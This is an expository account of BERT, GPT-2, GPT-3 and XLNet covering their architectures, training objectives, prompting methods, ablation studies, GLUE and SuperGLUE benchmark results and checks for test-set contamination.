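Devlin and colleagues trained two main models. BERT-Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads and 110 million weights. BERT-Large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads and 340 million weights. Both trained on the 800 million words of BooksCorpus and 2.5 billion words of running text from English Wikipedia.

Each model took four days to train, BERT-Base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-Large on 64. To save time, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps, because a full sequence of 512 tokens needs 16 times as many attention scores. They used full sequences for the last 10%, mainly so the network could learn the later positions.

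### Fine-tuning and the choice of a span

For the GLUE tasks, BERT's output layer multiplies the CLS vector by a small matrix and applies softmax, much as GPT's does with the last token's vector. For MNLI, this adds 3,072 new weights to BERT-Large's 340 million pretrained ones.

SQuAD needs a start and an end in the paragraph instead of a label. The input is the question followed by the paragraph, and fine-tuning adds only two vectors, $S$ for the start and $E$ for the end. If $T_i$ is BERT's final vector for token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

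$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

The formula for the end is the same, with $E$ in place of $S$. The score of a span from token $i$ to token $j$ is $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, and the system returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

Suppose the text were just "champion Denver Broncos", with start scores of 1, 4 and 1 and end scores of 0, 1 and 5. The answer would start at "Denver" with a probability of 0.91. "Denver Broncos" would score 4 + 5 = 9, ahead of "champion Denver Broncos" and "Broncos", which would each score 6.

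SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. For these, Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to put both the start and the end of the answer on the CLS token. The system gives an answer only if the best span in the paragraph outscores the CLS token by a margin they tuned on the development set.

### GLUE and SQuAD results

The table gives test scores from Devlin and colleagues. The scores are F1 for QQP and MRPC, Spearman correlation for STS-B, Matthews correlation for CoLA, and accuracy for the rest.

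| Task | GPT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as training | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| MNLI, other genres | 81.4 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Test average without WNLI | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

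The averages in the last row are higher than the official GLUE scores of 72.8 for GPT and 80.5 for BERT-Large, mostly because the averages leave out WNLI. They also count MNLI twice and use one metric per task, while the official score averages two metrics for QQP, MRPC and STS-B.

WNLI also affects the gap between the models. A copy of the leaderboard in *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) lists WNLI scores of 53.4 for GPT and 65.1 for BERT. OpenAI had submitted its model's real predictions, while Google had submitted the more common answer for every example. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) lists an overall score of 74.1 for GPT with the same constant answer on WNLI. So 1.3 points of the official 7.7-point gap come from the choice of what to submit for WNLI.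 Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their own average to be fair to GPT, which reduced the gap to 7.0.

About two-thirds of that gap comes from CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE, the four tasks in the table with fewer than 10,000 training examples. On RTE, where GPT had barely beaten chance, BERT-Large scored 14.1 points higher. On GLUE's diagnostic set, the leaderboard lists 39.6 for BERT-Large and 29.8 for GPT, both far below the human average of 80.

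On SQuAD 1.1, Google's best entry scored 87.4 exact match and 93.2 F1 on the test set, above the leaderboard's human scores of 82.3 and 91.2. The entry combined seven BERT-Large models that were first trained on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset. An earlier system, nlnet, had already passed the human F1 with 91.7. A single BERT-Large with the same extra training reached 91.8 F1, compared with 85.8 for the single ELMo system. On the harder SQuAD 2.0, BERT-Large scored 83.1 F1, 5.1 points above the previous best system but 6.4 below humans. BERT also set a record of 86.3% on SWAG, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings.

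### BERT against a left-to-right copy

Devlin and colleagues made BERT-Base the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two. BERT-Base's test average without WNLI was 4.5 points higher, but the two models differed in more than direction:

- BERT trained on about four times as much text, and on Wikipedia as well as books.
- Its training batches held up to 128,000 words, and GPT's held 32,000.
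- BERT learned its CLS and SEP tokens during pretraining, whereas GPT first met its marker tokens during fine-tuning.
- Google chose a learning rate for each task, and OpenAI used nearly the same one throughout.

BERT also differed from GPT in its use of next-sentence prediction. To separate the effects of these differences, Devlin and colleagues trained variants of BERT-Base on the same data with the same settings. One variant dropped next-sentence prediction. Another dropped it and also predicted words from left to right, as GPT does. The scores below are for the development sets, with F1 for SQuAD 1.1 and accuracy for the rest.

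| Variant | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| No next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, no next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same, with an LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The full BERT-Base beats the left-to-right version by 9.2 points on MRPC and 10.7 on SQuAD. The models in the second and third rows were both trained without next-sentence prediction, so the gap between them shows the effect of using context from both sides. That gap is 9.0 points on MRPC and 10.1 on SQuAD, but only 1.8 on MNLI and about half a point on QNLI and SST-2.

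Part of the SQuAD gap arises because a left-to-right model has to score "Denver" as the start of an answer without using the next word. Devlin and colleagues added a new LSTM that ran in both directions over the model's output, and this recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points. The remaining 3.0 points are a better estimate of how much using context on both sides of a word during pretraining improved the SQuAD score. The same LSTM made the MRPC score slightly worse.

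MRPC's development set has only 408 pairs, and Google's notes on its code say that repeated runs of BERT-Base scored between 84% and 88%. A drop of nine points is well outside that range, but the 0.2 points that MRPC lost without next-sentence prediction are too few to distinguish from variation between runs. That objective made a clear difference only on QNLI, where removing it lowered the score by 3.5 points, and *RoBERTa* (2019) reported that models did as well or slightly better without it.

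The left-to-right version of BERT scored 82.1% on the MNLI development set, the same as GPT's test score, even though it trained on Wikipedia as well as books. The extra text alone seems to have done little for MNLI, though scores on two different sets are only roughly comparable. Devlin and colleagues did not train the other obvious alternative, a pair of Transformers running in opposite directions like ELMo's LSTMs. They argued that it would take twice as much computation and that the right-to-left half could not use the question when judging the answer.

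### Larger models did better even on small tasks

Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in six sizes. The table gives average development-set accuracy over five fine-tuning runs and perplexity on masked words, which cannot be compared with ELMo's perplexity on next words.

| Layers | Heads | Vector length | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 768 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 5.84 |
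| 6 | 3 | 768 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 768 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 12 | 768 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 16 | 1,024 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 3.23 |

Accuracy rises with every step. The MRPC results are surprising because a network with hundreds of millions of weights could easily memorise about 3,600 sentence pairs without learning anything general from them. Pretraining evidently produced weights that needed only a little fine-tuning. The returns were already shrinking, though, as going from 12 to 24 layers at the same width added 0.9 points on each of MNLI and MRPC.

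Large models were also less dependable on small datasets. Fine-tuning BERT-Large sometimes failed, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times with different random starts and kept the model that did best on the development set. Phang and colleagues used 20 restarts for each small task. A team that fine-tunes BERT-Large only once will therefore probably score lower than the published result.

Fine-tuning all the weights was not always necessary. Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-Base and trained a new LSTM on vectors from its top four layers to find names in news text. The LSTM reached a development F1 of 96.1, compared with 96.4 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did not bring a weaker network up to BERT's level. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned a variant of ELMo in the same way as GPT and BERT, and it averaged 62.2 on the test sets of the nine GLUE tasks, compared with 80.4 for BERT.

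### Other teams build on the released weights

At the start of November 2018, Google released BERT's code and pretrained weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Google Research said anyone could train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of its cloud TPUs, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. By 5 November, Hugging Face had a version for PyTorch, a rival to Google's TensorFlow software. Graphics processors with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory could not reproduce most of the BERT-Large results, but they could handle BERT-Base.

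BERT had the best scores and needed few additions for a new task. This helps explain why other teams chose it over the models from OpenAI and the Allen Institute, whose weights were also public. With BERT's released weights, a team could skip pretraining, which took four days on 64 chips, and work only on fine-tuning, which took about an hour.

Phang and colleagues took the pretrained BERT-Large, trained it on a task with plenty of labels, usually MNLI, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. Their nine-task test score rose from 80.4 to 81.8. About three-quarters of the increase came from RTE, which went from 70.1% to 80.1%. MNLI and RTE are both entailment tasks, so the main effect was that the model could apply what it learned from MNLI's large dataset to RTE's small one.

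A group at Microsoft then trained the released BERT-Large on all the GLUE tasks at once before fine-tuning it on each. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) reports an official GLUE score of 82.7 for this system, MT-DNN, in February 2019. By April the same group had reached 83.7 with knowledge distillation. For each of four tasks, they averaged the predicted probabilities of three fine-tuned models, then trained a single network to match those averages as well as the correct labels. The averages add information because they distinguish a sentence that is 60% likely to be positive from one that is 99% likely, while both can have the same label.

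This last system used the same pretrained network as the original BERT-Large, but its official score was 3.2 points higher. Just over half of the gain came from RTE, where accuracy had reached 85.1%.

The release also let outsiders check Google's choices. Facebook AI (2019) credited it with enabling the replication study that became RoBERTa, in which researchers kept BERT's basic design but changed its training.

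## 2019 to 2020: GPT-2 and GPT-3 are tested without fine-tuning

In February 2019, four months after BERT, OpenAI published GPT-2, a larger version of GPT. The researchers did not fine-tune it on labelled examples or report a GLUE score. They wrote each task as a piece of text and had the network continue it, as they had done on a small scale with GPT by adding "very" to film reviews. GPT-2 set records at predicting text but did poorly on most other tasks. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Given 32 examples per task in its input, it beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, the harder benchmark that had replaced GLUE.

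### Why predicting text includes performing tasks

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that training on one labelled dataset at a time produces "narrow experts" that fail when the data changes slightly. Training on many tasks at once might help, but the two most ambitious such projects had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. Radford and colleagues compared each combination to a single training example. Networks usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and nobody was likely to build thousands of labelled datasets.

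"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, points out that ordinary text contains examples of tasks such as translation. One web page in GPT-2's training data quotes someone who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" from the words before it has translated a word, even though nobody labelled the sentence as a translation exercise.

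The argument can also be made mathematically. An autoregressive model's training loss is a sum with one term for each token in the text. If the text is an English sentence followed by its French translation, a supervised translation system minimises only the terms for the French tokens. The full sum includes those terms, so a network that made every term as small as possible would also translate as well as possible. No real network gets that far, but Radford and colleagues found that, in a simplified setting, large language models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with labels.

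### WebText and byte-level tokens

This approach needs a lot of varied text. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, had plenty, but much of it was unintelligible. Radford and colleagues therefore used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, as a filter. They collected the 45 million outbound links that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for posts that other users like. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes, about two and a half times as much as BERT's training data. They called the collection WebText and left out Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it.

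GPT-2 also has a different vocabulary from BERT. A computer stores text as bytes, each with 256 possible values, and GPT-2's vocabulary starts from those 256 values. Byte pair encoding then repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the training text. It might first join "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". After 50,000 merges and the addition of a token that marks the end of a document, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. It can represent any string, including emoji and typos, because single bytes are always available. Starting from whole Unicode characters would have required more than 130,000 entries before the first merge.

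Plain byte-pair encoding wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different kinds of characters, such as letters and punctuation, with an exception for spaces.

OpenAI trained decoders in four sizes. The smallest had 12 layers and 117 million weights, like the original GPT, and the next had 345 million weights, about as many as BERT-Large. The third had 762 million. The name GPT-2 at first meant only the largest, which had 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 1.5 billion weights. All four could use up to 1,024 tokens of context, twice as many as GPT.

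### Perplexity and the text-prediction records

The first tests measured how well the networks predicted text from datasets they had not trained on. The main measure is again perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A model that gives the three words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3 has a perplexity of 11.9, as if it had chosen each word from about 12 equally likely ones. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 1. Short tokens are easier to predict than whole words, so measuring perplexity per token would have made models with small tokens look better. Radford and colleagues divided GPT-2's total log-probability for the whole text by the number of words in the dataset's own format.

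For two of the datasets, enwik8 and text8, the metric is instead bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all characters, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct character. GPT-2's 0.98 bits on text8 is equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely characters each time.

| Dataset | Measure | Previous record | Smallest model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
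| LAMBADA | Perplexity | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 59.2 | 46.0 | 63.2 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 85.7 | 87.7 | 93.3 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Accuracy | 82.3 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| enwik8 | Bits per character | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
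| text8 | Bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-2 beat the record on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was One Billion Word, whose sentences are shuffled, so a model cannot use earlier sentences from the same document as context. Many of the previous records came from models that had trained on the dataset they were tested on. GPT-2 had not, but it had trained on far more text. This helps explain its large lead on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have only one to two million training tokens each.

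Formatting also affected GPT-2's scores. In some of the datasets, punctuation is split from words or rare words are replaced with a placeholder. Radford and colleagues undid as much of this as they could before testing, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Its lead on WikiText-103 is only 0.8 points, so that record probably depended on the clean-up.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, in cases where people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 initially got 52.7% right. Most of its wrong answers were sensible continuations of the sentence but could not end it, so Radford and colleagues blocked very common words, and accuracy rose to 63.2%. The previous record-holder could choose only words already in the passage, which ruled out 19% of the answers. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts human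 accuracy above 95%.

GPT-2 also did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the source of GLUE's WNLI task. A language model can take this test by comparing the probabilities of "Ben lent Carl money because Ben was broke" and "Ben lent Carl money because Carl was broke", without the conversion into sentence pairs that caused so much trouble in WNLI. GPT-2 raised the record from 63.7% to 70.7% of the 273 problems, a gain of 19 problems. Guessing would get about half right, and people get more than 92%.

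### Turning a task into a prompt

To get a summary from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write before a summary. Text that sets up a task in this way is called a prompt. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, picking each at random from the two most likely, and the researchers took the first three sentences as the summary.

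GPT-2's output read like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed. Its ROUGE score, which measures overlap in words and phrases with a human-written summary, averaged 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. The article's first three sentences scored 31.6, and the best trained system scored 32.8. Without the cue "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the cue clearly changed what the network produced.

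The best result came on CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents. The prompt contained the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 F1 on the development set, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 sometimes used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

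The translation prompt listed pairs of sentences in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. This was slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated sentence pairs. Even 11.5 surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had filtered non-English pages out of WebText. They found only about 10 megabytes of French left in it, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier systems trained without translated pairs had used.

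Factual questions were harder still. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and the smallest model answered no more than 1.0%. Systems that could look up documents got 30% to 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right. GPT-2's confidence did help predict its accuracy, since it was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability.

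Radford and colleagues called all these tests zero-shot because the network's weights never changed for the task. However, the prompts for translation and factual questions contained solved examples, which makes those tests few-shot in the terminology that the GPT-3 paper later made standard. Radford and colleagues judged the results "far from use-able" in practice.

### Checking for test answers in the training text

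WebText, the 8 million web pages used to train GPT-2, could have included some of the test text, so Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that occurred in both. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in six common text-prediction test sets also occurred in WebText. An average of 5.9% occurred in the test sets' own official training sets, and the figure was 13.2% for One Billion Word.

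Overlap between WebText and the test sets had a small effect on GPT-2's scores where it was measured. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on them, which raised its overall score by at most one point. WebText contained a passage that gave away the answer to only one Winograd problem. A search for identical runs of words cannot find paraphrases, so the true overlap could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain GPT-2's record scores.

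### GPT-2 and the BERT family

GPT-2 is a decoder descended from GPT. It came out after BERT, and the models that improved on BERT kept BERT's encoder design, so GPT-2 is not an ancestor of that family. It also doesn't belong in a ranking by GLUE score. Radford and colleagues planned to fine-tune it on GLUE but doubted that more data and more weights would make up for using only the words to the left of each position as context.

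Facebook's RoBERTa, an encoder, borrowed two ideas from GPT-2. It used a byte-level vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens because such a vocabulary can encode any text, although early tests had shown slightly worse results on some tasks. Its training data also included OpenWebText, a 38-gigabyte imitation of GPT-2's WebText training set that people outside OpenAI had built from web pages linked on Reddit.

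OpenAI kept WebText private, so others had to build an imitation. It also held back the largest GPT-2 model at first, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version in February 2019, the next in May and the full model in November. The generated text got much of the attention, but OpenAI had picked its published samples by hand. On subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable.

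### GPT-3 takes SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task

GPT-2's results had improved with size on nearly every test, so OpenAI built a much larger decoder, GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives its size as 175 billion weights, more than 100 times GPT-2's, and its training text as 570 gigabytes. Tom Brown and others at OpenAI tested it with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size in all three settings, and fastest with few-shot prompts.

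For SuperGLUE, each prompt contained 32 solved examples from the task's training set, followed by the new question. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn the task only from the prompt. The table gives test scores, averaged where a task has two metrics.

| Task | What the system has to do | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
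| CB | Judge whether a text entails a clause taken from it | 79.7 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer true or false | 47.1 | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news summary | 71.7 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text entails another | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
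| WSC | Work out who a pronoun refers to | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |
| SuperGLUE score | | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.0 |

BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples across the eight tasks. GPT-3 matched its overall score with only eight examples per prompt. No GPT-3 answer depended on more than 32 labelled examples, though the total per task was higher because most tasks used a new selection for every test question. GPT-3 also had about 500 times as many weights as BERT-Large, so their scores are weak evidence of which design uses computation more efficiently. The best fine-tuned system still scored 17.2 points higher than GPT-3.

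GPT-3's average combines very different results on individual tasks. It beat BERT-Large by 15 to 21 points on COPA, ReCoRD and WSC, which are easy to present as a choice between continuations. One COPA question gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two possible causes, "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". A language model can answer by comparing how probable each cause is after the word "because", which is very close to what it did in pretraining.

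GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC. In an example from the SuperGLUE paper, the system has to answer that "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". Brown and his colleagues tried several wordings of the task without success. GPT-3 was also weak on CB and RTE, and it stayed close to chance on most of Adversarial NLI, a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool language models. It scored between 34% and 40% on that set, where chance is 33%.

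All of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 scored poorly partly because it reads only from left to right, so it computes its vectors for the first sentence before it reads the second. That is plausible but unproven, because they did not train an encoder of the same size. GPT-3's vectors may still have separated the two senses of "board" despite its WiC score, because WiC required it to state the distinction in an answer. When researchers examined the vectors of ELMo's much smaller network directly, they found that it could separate word senses. WiC remained difficult for prompted models for several years. OpenCodePapers' *word sense disambiguation on words in context* lists 66.8 for Google's PaLM 2-L in 2023, with one example in the prompt, and 70.3 for a fine-tuned encoder from 2019 with 110 million weights.

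### Benchmarks without training sets

Wang and colleagues chose only tasks with existing public training data for SuperGLUE in 2019. At the time, benchmarks partly tested how much a system could learn from its training set, so a task's difficulty depended partly on the size of that set. GPT-3 could score respectably with only a small part of the training data. Test designers could now consider tasks without thousands of labelled examples, and several later tests for prompted models supplied only a handful.

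Prompting created new problems for comparing models. Two teams could get different scores from the same model by wording the task differently, and a team that chose its wording by checking development scores was using more labelled data than its prompt contained. Keeping test questions out of the training data also became harder. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in. The researchers considered retraining too expensive, so they could only estimate the effect afterwards, as Radford and colleagues had done for GPT-2.

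*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) tested PET, a method that turns each example into a fill-in-the-blank exercise for a masked language model. For BoolQ, one version gives the passage, the question and then "Answer:" with a blank, which the model fills with a word that stands for yes or no. PET updates the model's weights on 32 labelled examples per task and also uses up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. It reached a SuperGLUE score similar to GPT-3's with a model less than a hundredth of the size, so learning a task from 32 labelled examples did not require a huge decoder or fixed weights.

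## Mid-2019: XLNet's new training objective and RoBERTa's longer training

In June 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google published XLNet, which is about the same size as BERT-Large but learns by predicting words in a random order. It took first place on GLUE. In July, Facebook AI published RoBERTa, which kept BERT's masked language modelling and trained for much longer on ten times as much text. RoBERTa's official GLUE score was 88.5 and XLNet's was 88.4. The XLNet team credited its gains over BERT to a better objective, while Facebook's researchers thought BERT had not been trained enough.

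### Two objections to masked words

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) criticized BERT for predicting each hidden word separately. Its example is "New York is a city" with "New" and "York" hidden. BERT has to predict both words from "is a city", and its guess for one doesn't affect its guess for the other.

Suppose the two missing words are "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The best BERT can do is give "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Multiplying these gives "New Angeles" a probability of 0.25, the same as "New York". An autoregressive model would give "New" a probability of 0.5, and "York" a probability of 1 after "New".

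This flaw affects only words that are hidden together. BERT hides 15% of tokens at random, so when it predicts "York", "New" is still visible about 85% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also objected to the mask token, which appears throughout BERT's pretraining but never in a real task. They argued that BERT's rule of leaving some of the words to be predicted unchanged doesn't solve this, because it can apply to only a few of them. If most stayed visible, the network could just copy them. The mismatch seems to have done little harm after fine-tuning, though, since Devlin and colleagues got almost the same MNLI accuracy when they masked every word to be predicted.

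### Predicting words in a random order

Autoregressive models have neither problem, but GPT can use only the words to the left of the one it is predicting. XLNet avoids this limit by using the chain rule of probability, which works for any order of the words. The five words of "New York is a city" have 5! = 120 possible orders, and multiplying the predicted probabilities in any of these orders gives a valid probability for the whole sentence.

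For each piece of training text, XLNet draws an order $\mathbf{z}$ at random and predicts the words in that order. If $z_t$ is the position that comes $t$-th, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\ldots,x_{z_{t-1}})\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all orders. Suppose the order is "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", and the network has to predict the last two. With $C$ for the visible words "is a city", BERT's objective for the same two words is

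$$\log p(\text{New}\mid C)+\log p(\text{York}\mid C)$$

and XLNet's is

$$\log p(\text{New}\mid C)+\log p(\text{York}\mid C,\text{New})$$

In another order, "York" comes before "New", so the network learns to predict "New" from "York", which a left-to-right model is never trained to do. Over many orders, the network learns to predict each word from context on both sides.

Every word keeps its real position in the sentence, and the prediction order only determines which other words the attention mask hides from each word.

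Words early in an order are very hard to predict because they have little or no context, which slowed training in early tests. Yang and colleagues therefore had XLNet predict only the last sixth or so of each order, about as few words per sequence as BERT predicts. They chose these words in runs of one to five neighbours, and a run of three came with a context of 18 tokens.

### Why XLNet needs two vectors per word

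An ordinary Transformer cannot learn from this objective because its prediction does not depend on the position of the word being predicted. In GPT, the next word is always the one immediately to the right. In a random order, the word after "is", "a" and "city" in "New York is a city" could be the first word of the sentence or the second. The network would compute the same vector in both cases and give the same probabilities, even though the right answer is "New" for one position and "York" for the other.

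The network therefore needs the position it is predicting as an input, and this creates a conflict. When it predicts "New", its vector for the first position must not contain that word, or the task would be trivial, but when it goes on to predict "York", the vector for the first position must contain "New".

XLNet solves this by keeping two vectors for a position. The content vector $h$ includes the word itself, as in any Transformer. The query vector $g$ has the position and the earlier words in the order, but not the word. Each layer updates them like this:

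$$g_{z_t}\leftarrow\mathrm{Attention}(\text{query: } g_{z_t};\ \text{keys and values: } h_{z_1},\ldots,h_{z_{t-1}})$$

$$h_{z_t}\leftarrow\mathrm{Attention}(\text{query: } h_{z_t};\ \text{keys and values: } h_{z_1},\ldots,h_{z_t})$$

The two lines differ only in whether the keys and values include position $z_t$ itself. To predict "York", the network uses the query vector at the second position, which draws on the content vectors of "is", "a", "city" and "New". Both updates use the same weights. The query vectors are needed only for pretraining, so fine-tuning drops them and uses a normal network that can use context on both sides.

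XLNet also took two features from Transformer-XL, the earlier autoregressive model it is named after. It encodes the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, and it stores the vectors from the previous stretch of text for use in processing the next. Neither feature is part of the new objective, which complicates any comparison with BERT.

### XLNet and BERT on the same text

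XLNet's most striking early result was on RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question comes with a passage, usually more than 300 words long, and four possible answers. BERT-Large had scored 72.0% on the test set, and XLNet scored 81.75%.

But XLNet had trained on 126 gigabytes of text, about ten times as much as BERT, and had processed four times as many sequences. In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called the comparison a little unfair and asked for one with both models trained on the same text. The reviewer also wanted XLNet compared with the version of BERT that masks whole words, released in May.

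Yang and colleagues added this comparison, for which they trained XLNet on only the books and Wikipedia text used for BERT. For each task, they compared it with the best of three versions of BERT-Large: the original, one trained with whole-word masking, and one trained without next-sentence prediction. These results are in the table between those for the original BERT and the full XLNet. All scores are for development sets except the first and last RACE figures, which are test scores.

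| Task | Original BERT-Large | Best BERT-Large, same text | XLNet, same text | XLNet, all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 72.0 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| MNLI | 86.6 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| QNLI | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| RTE | 70.4 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
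| MRPC | 88.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 60.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| STS-B | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

Trained on the same text, XLNet beats BERT on every task, even though BERT's score for each task is the best of three. But the margins are much smaller than the headline ones. On MNLI, the full gap of 3.2 points splits into 0.7 from a better BERT, 1.1 from XLNet's design, and 1.4 from more text and training. On RACE, the design accounts for only about 2.3 of the nearly 10 points.

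Trained on the same text as BERT, XLNet averages 1.7 points higher across the eight GLUE tasks in the table. More than half of that difference comes from RTE, where XLNet leads by 7.2 points. RTE has only 277 development examples, so this lead amounts to about 20 of them.

Yang and colleagues trained models of BERT-Base's size on BERT's training text to separate the effect of the objective from the effects of the other changes. The development scores are medians of five runs. Each of the last four rows shows the result of changing one thing in the version of XLNet that predicts one token in six.

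| Model | RACE | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| BERT's objective with Transformer-XL | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| XLNet, predicting one token in seven | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 92.7 |
| XLNet, predicting one token in six | 66.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| Without memory | 65.6 | 80.2 | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| Without runs of neighbouring words | 66.0 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
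| Without training in both reading directions | 66.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 92.7 |
| With next-sentence prediction | 66.8 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |

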